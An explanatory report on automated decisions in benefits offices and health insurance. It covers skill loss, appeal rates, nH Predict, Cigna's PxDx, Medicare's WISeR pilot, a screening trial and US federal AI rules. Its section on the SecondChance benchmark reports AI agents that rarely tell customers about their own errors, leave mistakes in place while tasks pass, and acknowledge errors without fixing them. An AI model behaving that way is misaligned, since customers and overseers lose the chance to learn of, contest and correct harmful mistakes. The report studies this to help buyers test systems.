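The benefits office receives about 1,920 claims a week. If it has cut its staff from 100 to 20, the remaining staff can decide about 385 of them. Withdrawing the AI would then add more than 1,500 claims to the backlog every week. If hiring and training replacements took six months, about 40,000 people would be waiting by the time the new staff started. The office might well keep a faulty system running because the alternative looked worse. The South African government's lawyer made this argument about its automated grant checks.

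Some employers have already had to reverse moves to replace human work with AI. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of hundreds of customer-service agents and matched them on customer satisfaction. In 2025 it began recruiting customer-service staff again, and its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality. The same year, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed customer-service job cuts announced after it introduced an AI voice bot. The union said that calls had been increasing, and the bank admitted that it had been wrong to consider the jobs redundant. Neither company appears to have published error rates for its AI and its staff on the same enquiries. The bank reversed the cuts early enough for the affected workers to stay, which is much easier than rebuilding a team that has left.

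### How much practice keeps a skill

Workers who stay may still lose the ability to do the job unaided. Singh and colleagues model this for workers who get less done correctly in a given time than the AI does. Each worker personally works on a share h of cases and leaves the rest to the AI, which fails in a share π of cases. Skill grows at a rate proportional to φ × π × h, where φ is the rate of learning, because the model assumes that people learn only when they work on cases and the AI sometimes fails. It fades at a rate proportional to γ × (1 − h), where γ is the rate of skill loss. Skill holds steady when the two are equal:

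φ × π × h = γ × (1 − h), so h = γ / (φπ + γ)

If people learn and forget at the same rate (γ = φ), they must work on 83% of cases when the AI fails 20% of the time, and 95% when it fails 5% of the time. A more reliable AI requires more human work because people have fewer failures to learn from. Bauer applies the formula to several occupations and gets 75% for software development and 92% for radiology, where the AI is assumed to fail less often. The inputs for these occupations are rough values chosen to fit published studies, not measurements.

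Taken literally, the formula leaves little reason to buy a reliable AI, since workers would have to keep doing nearly everything. But the result depends heavily on the assumption about learning. People can also learn by checking an output that turns out to be correct. Bauer adds this to the model as a fraction κ of what a failure teaches:

h = γ / (φ × [κ + π × (1 − κ)] + γ)

With γ = φ, the required share of cases changes a lot:

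| What checking a correct output teaches | AI fails on 20% of cases | AI fails on 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (κ = 0) | 83% | 95% |
| Half as much as a failure (κ = 0.5) | 63% | 66% |
| As much as a failure (κ = 1) | 50% | 50% |

So the conclusion that better AI requires more practice holds unless κ is 1, but the effect becomes small well before that. Bauer thinks κ is close to zero, citing the mammogram study. But that study measured how readers judged images while looking at wrong advice, not what they learned from checking correct advice. A worker who decides a claim without AI presumably learns as much whether or not the AI would have got it right. If all practice were done this way, the AI's failure rate would drop out of the formula and the required share would be 50%.

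The model also assumes that people who perform at least as well as the AI never lose skill. But performance in the model means the amount of work done correctly in a given time, so an AI that is equally accurate but faster outperforms the workers, and their skill can fade.

The best-known field evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues and Bauer both cite, of endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, they found at least one in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, a fall of about a fifth. The study was observational, other researchers have disputed that AI caused the decline, and the paper now carries a correction that restores an omitted variable.

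If the decline is real, it supports the worry about lost skill. Doctors using such a tool still carry out the whole examination, so taking part in every case may not be enough to maintain a skill when the AI handles detection. But the study doesn't measure how fast doctors learn or forget, and it can't show whether they would need more practice if the AI were better. Singh and colleagues also cite school students who did worse than their classmates once they lost access to an AI tutor, and programmers who learned a new software library with AI and were then worse at reading and debugging code unaided. Both groups were still learning, so they may have failed to acquire a skill rather than lost one.

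Employers have limited reason to pay for practice. In the model by Singh and colleagues, a firm that values its workers only as a fallback gives them less practice the more reliable it expects the AI to become, because it expects to need them less. In the last period it plans for, it gives them none. The office's managers could reason the same way if they consider only the current budget. Paying for practice is riskier still when staff can leave, because another employer may benefit from it. However, a firm may also offer more practice to attract workers who care about keeping their skills.

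In the formula, h is the share of one worker's cases, not of the whole office's, so some workers can keep their skills while the AI decides most claims. The benefits office could have 20 workers decide a random fifth of all claims without AI, and let the AI handle the other 80,000. Those workers would keep their skills however reliable the AI became. Their decisions on easy claims would also supply the human baseline that a gated system needs. Twenty people could not replace the AI immediately, but they could take over the most urgent claims and train new staff.

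## Finding and undoing wrong decisions: automated review in health insurance

Keeping skilled staff helps a wrongly refused claimant only if the case gets back to them, and in many offices that depends on the claimant. The claimant has to learn of the decision, contest it and win, and then get a remedy in time for it to matter. In the formula for lasting harm, r_k stands for recoverability, the share of an error's cost that somebody repairs. For a wrongful denial that only the claimant can challenge, it is:

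r = share who learn of the denial × share of those who contest it × share of those who win × share of the harm that the remedy repairs

Because the shares multiply, recoverability is low whenever hardly anyone contests a denial, however fair the appeals are.

Suppose the benefits office's workers and an AI system each make 1,000 wrongful denials a year. Claimants denied by the workers can phone someone who can reopen the file, and staff correct 500 of the mistakes this way. Claimants denied by the AI system have no phone line and can only file a formal appeal. Of the 1,000 wrongly denied, 100 appeal and 80 win.

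| | Workers, with a phone line | AI, with formal appeals only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Corrected | 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 | 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 80 |
| Never corrected | 500 | 920 |

The AI makes no more wrongful denials than the workers, but fewer of its denials are corrected, so 420 more people a year go without money they are owed. The gap is almost the same after accounting for how long corrections take. Assume that a phone call repairs 90% of the harm because it comes within days, and that an appeal repairs only half because it takes months. The remaining harm would then equal that of 550 uncorrected denials with the workers and 960 with the AI.

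Fairer appeals would hardly help, because 900 wrongful denials would stand even if every appeal succeeded. Appeals with the same success rate would correct as many denials as the phone line does only if 62.5% of wrongly refused claimants appealed. Greater accuracy could also close the gap, but only if the AI made no more than about 540 wrongful denials. The simplest solution is to keep the phone line and add its cost to the price of the AI system.

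### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Real patients appeal about as rarely as the claimants in the example. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some people with disabilities. Many enrollees choose a Medicare Advantage plan, which a private insurer runs. These plans often require prior authorization, meaning that a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed the figures that insurers reported to the government for 2023 and 2024. It found that patients and doctors appealed only a little over one in ten refusals and that insurers at least partly reversed about eight in ten of those, so about nine in ten of all refusals stood.

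A former healthcare executive who looked at insurers more broadly found little usable data, but it showed a similar pattern. Patients appealed 7% of denied claims and won two-thirds of those appeals, according to The Hertel Report's *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny*. Insurers therefore reversed fewer than 5% of their denials.

The success rate of appeals covers only the denials that somebody appealed, so it is not the error rate of all the original decisions. A June 2026 letter from members of Congress (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026) comes close to treating the two as the same. The letter cites a 2018 report by the health department's inspector general as finding that appeals overturned 75% of denied Medicare Advantage requests. The 75% is a share of appealed denials, which were only about 1% of all denials, so appeals overturned fewer than one denial in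 100. The letter words a newer figure, 95% for care after a hospital stay, in the same way.

The error rate among all denials depends on the ones that nobody appealed:

Error rate among all denials = a × o + (1 − a) × u

Here a is the share of denials that are appealed, o is the share of appeals that succeed, and u is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The formula assumes that appeal rulings are correct. Appeal records provide a and o, but not u. If a is 10% and o is 80%, the error rate could be anywhere from 8%, if every unappealed denial was right, to 98%, if every one was wrong.

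There are good reasons to expect u to be lower than o. Doctors probably put their effort into the cases they are most likely to win. An appeal may also include a scan or test result that the first reviewer didn't have, so a reversal doesn't always mean the reviewer misjudged the file. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can.

An office can't tell from its appeals whether u is low or high, so somebody has to recheck denials that nobody appealed. For a 2022 report, the inspector general had experts re-examine a random sample of denials by large Medicare Advantage insurers. They concluded that 13% of the refused prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. With the appeal figures in the example, an overall rate of 13% would mean that about 6% of the unappealed denials were wrong. Michigan's unemployment agency, by contrast, reversed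 about 70% of its unappealed fraud findings once it reviewed them.

None of these figures separates decisions by software from decisions by staff, so they can't show which of the two is more accurate.

### nH Predict and PxDx

The best-known error rate for an insurer's algorithm, 90%, is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The algorithm, nH Predict, comes from a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth and estimates how long a patient will need nursing or rehabilitation care after leaving hospital. In 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth. They alleged that the company used the tool to cut off care that doctors considered necessary, although it knew that the tool had a 90% error rate.

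The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, then out of 10,000 denials, patients appeal 20 and win 18. The error rate among all 10,000 could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. The families may well be right that the denials were often wrong, but the 90% figure can't establish that. It also doesn't show how the tool compares with case managers who work without it. If the inspector general's 95% figure for care after a hospital stay is right, patients who appeal such denials usually win whichever insurer they have, so a 90% success rate wouldn't show that nH Predict is unusually bad.

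UnitedHealth says it uses nH Predict as a guide to the care a patient may need, not to make coverage decisions, which it says follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several of the families' claims but let them continue with those for breach of contract. UnitedHealth had until 29 April 2026 to hand over tens of thousands of documents about the tool, according to Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*. No court appears to have ruled on the tool's accuracy. An expert might be able to measure it from the documents if they include predictions that can be compared with the care patients turned out to need.

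At another insurer, Cigna, the dispute was over whether doctors had looked at the cases at all. ProPublica reported in 2023 that a Cigna system called PxDx checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those for which the company would cover the test or treatment. The system grouped the mismatches into batches, and Cigna's doctors signed the denials without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

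Cigna predicted in company documents that about 5% of patients would appeal. If wrongly refused patients appealed at that rate, about 95% of the wrong refusals would have stood even if every appeal succeeded. Neither ProPublica nor Cigna appears to have published an error rate for PxDx or for doctors who did open the files.

Cigna responded that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it denied nobody care because the review came after the treatment. When review follows treatment, a refund, even a late one, can almost fully compensate a patient wrongly billed a few hundred dollars. But an unexpected bill may also discourage the patient from having the next test.

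### How Medicare's WISeR pilot works

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of Medicare, began piloting it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as steroid injections in the spine. Six technology companies, one in each state, review the requests with the help of AI. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

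CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives doctors a choice between asking first and treating first:

| What the doctor does | What the contractor does | What can follow a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for approval before treating | Normally decides within three days, or two if delay could endanger the patient | The doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician |
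| Treats without asking | Requests the medical records and decides before Medicare pays | Medicare denies the claim, and the doctor or patient can appeal |
| Treats despite a refusal | Nothing further | Medicare denies the claim, and the doctor or patient can appeal |

A doctor or patient can therefore appeal formally only after the treatment. The notice that set up the pilot gives a right to appeal a denied claim, but not a refused request (Congressional Record, reproduced by congress.wiki, 2026). If a doctor won't risk going unpaid, the patient depends entirely on the doctor being willing to resubmit the request.

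The software can approve a request without a person, but a licensed clinician must confirm any refusal on medical grounds. This is a sensible way to share the work if wrongful denials are the worse error. PxDx and the experiment with recruiters both suggest that the amount of protection depends on how carefully the clinicians review the refusals. Critics question whether the reviewers have the time and authority to overrule the software, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026).

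The contractors earn money from refusals. For each refused request that stands, CMS pays:

Payment = usual Medicare spending on the service × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025, because the contractor can't take credit for those savings. The quality multiplier is 100% for a contractor that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for 60% to 84%, and 90% for less than that.

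Suppose Medicare usually spends $2,000 on a treatment and the discount is 10%. A contractor with the top quality score earns $450 for each refusal and nothing for an approval. With the worst score, it earns $405 for each refusal. It could make up that loss if lower standards led to 11% more refusals that were not overturned, although CMS could then impose other penalties.

CMS takes back the contractor's payment if the doctor or patient wins an appeal. It also pays nothing if the contractor approves the same request on resubmission within 120 days. These rules discourage wrongful denials only to the extent that people contest them. If doctors and patients got 8% of wrongful denials reversed, as in the benefits example, the contractor would keep its payment for the other 92%. In this example, it would receive an average of $414 per wrongful denial. When a patient gives up on a treatment, there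 is no claim to appeal.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that the design as a whole protects patients. The pilot does not change what Medicare covers. A contractor receives only one payment per patient for a given service but pays to review every resubmission, so a careless refusal can cost it money. CMS also says it will audit decisions regularly, and it can withhold a contractor's pay or remove it from the pilot. A doctor can earn an exemption by submitting at least ten requests and having 90% of them approved. The exemption is perhaps the best of these safeguards because it protects patients who would never have complained.

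### What happened in the first months

In March 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot. It published about 1,000 pages in September and over 800 more in October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*). Most of the evidence from inside the pilot covers its first few months, when problems were most likely.

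Some contractors did not tell doctors and patients what they had decided. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. CMS had learned that Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no letters announcing its prior authorization decisions. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a letter, some for 23 days. Virtix Health, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its "denial patterns". A doctor who isn't told why a request was refused can resubmit it but has to guess what was wrong.

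Other patients waited for a decision. According to EFF, one request went unanswered for 83 days. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered, an advocacy newsletter that draws on local reporting, reported in *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* that one patient in the state needed more than two months to overturn an incorrect denial.

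Denial rates are harder to interpret. In the first three months, two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests, and Virtix refused more than it approved. In Texas, the contractor approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis that the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) describes. If the 62% is what the software approved by itself, reviewers approved 58% of the requests that it had not. That would mean the reviewers were useful and the software alone would have been unreliable at deciding whom to refuse.

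AASM compares those figures with Medicare Advantage's 92% approval rate, which is unfair to WISeR because CMS chose the 13 services on the suspicion that doctors overuse them. Comparing contractors is more informative. In a presentation for the Ohio State Medical Association (2026), Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, said that it was approving about 80% of cases. That figure apparently excludes the 22% that it dismissed for reasons such as a service outside the pilot. Virtix had approved fewer than half. The figures cover different periods, and the patients and paperwork may also differ, but a gap that wide suggests that a patient's chances of approval depended partly on which company reviewed the request.

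CMS did act on some of these problems. When Innovaccer missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal, CMS demanded a corrective action plan and threatened to withhold payments. It later required a plan from Virtix for failing to make decisions within 72 hours, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). Genzeon took "full responsibility" for its backlog and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late start and said its faults were technical and had not affected clinical review. As Hanson points out, the letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care.

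Innovaccer had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished. CMS would not postpone the launch, so Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Automatic approval costs Medicare money but spares patients from wrongful denials. Even so, doctors in Ohio complained in March about long waits for an answer, and one had seen three patients cry while waiting for approval of a spinal procedure.

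### Whether anyone measured accuracy

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between the WISeR contractors and human reviewers working without AI. EFF asked for records of any tests for accuracy, bias or invented information in the contractors' technology. Its list of what CMS has released includes contracts, status reports and a guide to quality measures, but no such comparison. CMS includes accuracy in the quality score and checks decisions against Medicare's coverage rules, so it may already hold much of the data needed for one. Lawmakers pressed the agency for more information in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

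CMS also has a partial human baseline. To calculate the discount, it estimates how often Medicare denied each service as medically unnecessary in 2025, before the pilot. This rate doesn't measure how often Medicare's decisions were wrong. If a contractor refuses 30% of requests for a service that Medicare used to deny 10% of the time, it may be catching waste that the old reviewers missed or refusing necessary care. To tell which, CMS would need independent clinicians to recheck a random sample of requests without knowing who had decided them or how.

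The first study of the pilot's effects, by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal JAMA, has the same problem. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that in the pilot's first six months, use of spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% compared with other states, and use of other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The study counted procedures for all patients, so the fall among the patients WISeR covers may have been larger.

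The study could not determine whether patients had needed the care they went without, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop*. CMS could still reasonably present the drop as a success, since reducing these services was the purpose. Part of the drop may also come from doctors who stopped proposing the treatments because of the paperwork. A patient who is never offered the treatment receives no refusal and has nothing to contest, so the case would not appear in the denial rate or the record of appeals.

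### Late payments and missed care

A wrong denial is easier to undo when it comes after treatment than when it comes before. If WISeR wrongly denies a claim after the treatment, the patient has already had the care and the doctor is waiting for money. Medicare can repair most of the damage by paying, even a year later, although a small practice may struggle in the meantime. If WISeR wrongly refuses a request before the treatment, the patient may spend the wait in pain, which a later approval can't undo.

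*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who has had a spinal injection every quarter for several years. Under the pilot, his clinic turned him away once for lack of approval, and he had to drive a total of ten hours to get one injection. Because he did get it, his case would presumably appear as an approval in the pilot's figures. For a patient on that schedule, a wait as long as the 83 days in CMS's records would take up about nine-tenths of the quarter that one injection is meant to cover.

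The formula accounts for this difference in the share of harm that the remedy repairs. That share stays close to 1 for a long time when a payment is late, but when treatment is delayed, it falls as the patient waits and can reach zero if the illness progresses beyond the point where the treatment works. Michigan and Australia eventually repaid people they had wrongly accused of fraud or debt, but money can't make up for a missed treatment in the same way.

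Reviewing a treatment after it is given, rather than before, changes the kind of harm an error does and moves most of the risk from the patient to the doctor. This works only if doctors are willing to take that risk, and they may not be when the treatment involves implanting an expensive device. To protect patients further, an insurer could agree to pay for any treatment given while a dispute is open. It would then pay for some unnecessary care, which may be acceptable for a cheap injection but too expensive for a spinal implant.

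Urgent treatments leave the least time to correct a mistake. A CMS planning document from June 2025, which EFF published, lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans among the services the pilot could add in later years. An error rate that might be tolerable for routine injections could be too high for these services, even if the contractors were as accurate as human reviewers.

### Whether AI agents repair their own mistakes

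Few people contest a wrong decision, so it would help a great deal if the AI found and repaired its own mistakes. This is becoming more important as offices use AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools, such as by changing a customer's record or sending a payment. The *SecondChance* benchmark (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, November 2026) tested how well agents find and correct their own mistakes.

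The researchers used real mistakes, collected from ten AI models as they attempted 487 simulated tasks, such as helping a telephone customer or managing someone's personal apps. In one, an agent switched on roaming for the wrong phone line, and the software reported success. For 129 of these mistakes, the researchers restored the exact situation just after the error and let 12 models carry on from there. Each model faced the same mistake with four levels of help, which made 5,760 runs in all.

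A run counted as a complete recovery only if the agent corrected the error, did no new damage and finished the task. In the customer-service tasks, it also had to tell the customer about the error and follow the company's rules. The table gives the results for all the models together and for the best one, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which did not take the tasks with personal apps:

| What the agent was told | All models: corrected | All models: fully recovered | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: fully recovered |
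|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| That an earlier action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Which action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| How to repair it | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

Telling most models that they had made a mistake, or even which action was wrong, made almost no difference. Repair instructions helped much more, but someone has to find the error and work out the remedy before writing them, and by then that person could often make the correction directly.

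The percentages partly reflect how hard the errors were to fix. The researchers proved that 15 of the 129 could not be corrected with the tools available, and they found no fix for another 57. They had successfully corrected the remaining 57 themselves before the test. In the two sets of tasks given to all the models, the best model fully recovered from 54% of these fixable errors when it had instructions, and half of the models recovered from fewer than 10%. Twelve of the 57 were never corrected by any model.

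An ordinary accuracy score would have missed much of this. In the tasks with personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the usual test of success left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. A benefits office that counted completed tasks would record those 40 runs as correct. In one set of tasks, agents with repair instructions corrected the error in 84 runs but then undid the correction in 13 of them.

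Most of the agents also rarely told the customer about the error, and customers can't contest a mistake they don't know about. Without repair instructions, GPT-6.1-sol mentioned the error in 74% of its customer-service runs, but no other model did so in more than 6%. When given repair instructions, some models acknowledged the error but didn't correct it. For example, gpt-oss-20b acknowledged it in 61% of its customer-service runs and corrected it in none.

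SecondChance has no human baseline, so it can't show that people repair their mistakes more often than agents do. Clerks also overlook their own errors, and some would hide them. In most runs, the agent took over from a different model, which may be harder than reviewing its own work. Ten of the 12 models were open models that anyone can download, and the main test did not include the strongest models available. GPT-6.1-sol did so much better than the others on the customer-service tasks that results for newer systems could look quite different. The rates also don't measure how often agents make errors, because the researchers selected situations in which one had already occurred.

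Dokme and colleagues followed 30 of the original task attempts step by step to see when a correction stopped being possible. In the nine cases where they could identify the exact moment, correction became impossible as soon as the agent took the wrong action. In 14 others, the error was still fixable when the task ended. An office can prepare for the first kind of error by requiring a person to approve any action that the software cannot reverse, such as sending a payment. It can prepare for the second by keeping the old value of every record that an agent changes, so that staff can restore it.

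## What a buyer should test and what the rules require

The benefits office can turn all of this into an acceptance test, which a system must pass before it decides real claims and keep passing afterwards. The numbers below are only examples, but the office can measure every condition:

| What the office tests | Condition | When the office can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of errors | At most $10 per claim more than the workers' | Pilot, then regular samples |
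| Severe errors | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 claims, with 95% confidence | Pilot; stricter limits need monitoring |
| Results by group | Wrongful denials on fewer than 2% of claims in every group | Pilot with extra claims from small groups, then regular samples |
| Repeated errors | The vendor fixes any fault behind three or more wrong decisions, and the office retests | Pilot for existing forms, monitoring for new ones |
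| Volume | At most 125 claims a week at first | After launch |
| Return to human work | With the AI off, staff decide every urgent claim within a week | Rehearsal before launch and every six months |
| Faulty batches | Staff find a large fault within four weeks and reverse its decisions within two more | Drill before launch, then monitoring |

### What the pilot can check

At $3,000 per wrongful denial and $500 per wrongful payment, the workers' errors cost $5.0 million a year, or $50 per claim. The cost condition is a non-inferiority test with a margin of $10 per claim, so the office accepts up to $1 million a year of extra harm in return for speed and savings. The AI that makes 4,000 wrongful denials is as accurate as the workers, but it fails because its errors cost $125 per claim. The higher threshold for denial reduces that to $44, so the same AI passes even though it is now less accurate.

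The office can run the pilot on past claims, so that the AI harms nobody while it is being tested. The office gives the AI each file as it stood when the claim arrived, then compares the AI's decision with the workers'. The claims should come from many months and employers.

Suppose the AI's errors cost the same as the workers', and half of each side's errors fall on the same claims. The office then needs about 7,800 claims for an 80% chance that the system passes. A claim that both sides would pay doesn't affect the difference between them, because they are either both right or both making the same wrongful payment. Investigators therefore need to recheck only the roughly 1,500 claims that at least one side denied, without knowing which side denied them. At $400 each, the rechecks cost about $600,000.

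The office can use the same investigations to find severe errors, if it defines these as wrongful denials of people with no other income. The AI could make at most three severe errors in 7,800 claims and still meet the limit of 1 in 1,000. That limit allows up to 100 severe errors a year, which many people would find too many. A pilot of this size can't test a much stricter limit, because even finding no severe errors would rule out only rates above about 1 in 2,600. After launch, the office can look for rarer severe errors by rechecking more of the denials that leave someone without income.

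The pilot needs extra claims from small groups to measure their wrongful denial rates precisely enough. A group that makes up a tenth of claimants would supply 780 claims. If the AI wrongly denied eight of them, the 95% confidence interval would reach just above 2%, and the system would fail for that group. With 15 wrongful denials in 1,500 claims, the rate would be about the same, but the interval would end below 1.7%.

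Investigators should also record the cause of each wrong decision. If three errors in 7,800 claims share a cause, the office can expect nearly 40 such errors a year at the same rate, and many more if a large employer adopts the form that causes them. A pilot cannot test payslip designs that do not exist yet, so the office still needs to recheck 100 random decisions each month, including payments.

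### What has to wait for the rollout

The cap on volume limits how many people a fault can hurt before the office stops it:

Weekly cap = wrong decisions the office can quickly correct / (share of claims a fault might affect × weeks to find and stop it)

If the office can quickly correct 50 decisions, and a fault might affect 10% of claims for four weeks, the cap is 125 claims a week. The office could then double the cap each month if its checks find no serious fault. In the arrangement where 20 workers keep a fifth of all claims, the AI would reach its full share of about 1,540 a week in the fifth month. A fault affecting 10% of claims would by then cause about 620 wrong decisions in four weeks. The 20 workers could reopen those claims in under two weeks, but only by setting their other work aside.

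A monthly sample of 100 decisions is almost certain to include a fault that affects 10% of claims. But there is more than a one-in-three chance that it would miss a fault that affects 1% of claims, so the four-week limit is realistic only for common faults. Before launch, the office can rehearse the reversal by planting a fault, such as misreading one employer's payslips, in a copy of the system and timing how long staff take to list every affected claim.

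Rehearsing the return to human work is more disruptive, because staff have to decide real claims with the AI switched off. Twenty workers can keep up with only a fifth of the claims, so they can meet the condition only if no more than a fifth are urgent. It is better to discover a staff shortage before launch, while the office can still keep the people it planned to let go.

### A screening trial that counted missed cancers

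The Swedish breast-screening programme tested AI in a way that resembles parts of this test. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, the AI helped radiologists detect cancers and decided whether one or two of them would read each mammogram, so a person still read every image. About 90% went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

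The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The researchers could therefore use later diagnoses to count missed cancers, which can do far more harm than false alarms. They set a non-inferiority margin of 20%.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
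|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that also reports a 44.2% cut in radiologists' reading workload and no significant increase in false alarms. Another review, *Augmentation or erosion*, reports that 1.5% of each group had a false alarm in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

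An accuracy figure would have hidden the improvement. More than 99% of the women had no cancer, so both methods were right about 98% of the time. AI-supported screening was better because it found a larger share of the cancers. Gommers and colleagues also found that the improvement was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density.

The 12% reduction in interval cancers could be due to chance, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end also means the AI only just met the 20% margin. Each group had about 53,000 women, but the comparison depended on roughly 82 interval cancers in one and 93 in the other. An office that wants to compare rare, serious errors can expect to need samples this large.

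AI-supported screening also found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Counting deaths would better show whether finding the extra cancers helped, but it would take many more years.

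The trial supports using AI with radiologists, not AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists. That result isn't enough to justify doing without radiologists, because similar detection rates don't show who would notice if the AI began to fail. Monitoring also has to continue after a rollout. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that with AI, detection in Denmark's national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

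### US federal rules on high-impact AI

The US rules closest to the acceptance test come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies. Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. AI that decides benefit claims or detects benefit fraud counts as high-impact unless an official documents why a particular system isn't.

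An agency must test such a system before deployment and assess its expected benefits against existing processes. It must then monitor the system, provide a fail-safe where practicable, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate. If the system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it. But M-25-21 sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require agencies to weigh one kind of error against another, so an agency could treat a wrongful denial and a wrongful payment as equally bad and still comply.

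Many of the systems in earlier sections would fall outside M-25-21. It binds federal agencies, not state ones such as Michigan's unemployment office. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which probably describes MiDAS and Robodebt. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the minimum practices, though agencies should still follow those practices where practicable. The exemption makes sense for a pilot run on past claims, but a pilot that decides current claims can harm claimants.

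The words "principal basis" leave another gap. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles federal hiring policy, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, the justification for the decision comes from that review. However, OPM accepts that human oversight alone does not exempt a system.

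A benefits agency that followed the same reasoning could skip the required testing and monitoring by having AI draft every denial and a worker approve it. The worker's approval doesn't prove that the review was independent. Cigna's doctors, for example, signed denials after an average of 1.2 seconds. An agency that relies on this exemption should measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

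Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses, while the Department of Energy reclassified two of its uses as not high-impact. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. The health department, which includes CMS, had not published an update.

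### Rules on buying AI

A companion memorandum on purchases, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), requires contracts to let agencies evaluate a system regularly, for example every three or six months. For independent evaluations, agencies must choose the data themselves. The data should resemble real cases as closely as possible, and the vendor should not have access to it. These rules address several weaknesses in vendors' tests, such as easy cases and training on the test questions.

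M-25-22 also encourages agencies to require vendors to restore an earlier version if a new one performs worse. This helps when an update causes the fault, but not when the original system was faulty or the claims have changed. Agencies should decide, where practicable, what would lead them to stop using a system. The memorandum does not require them to keep enough staff to take over its work.

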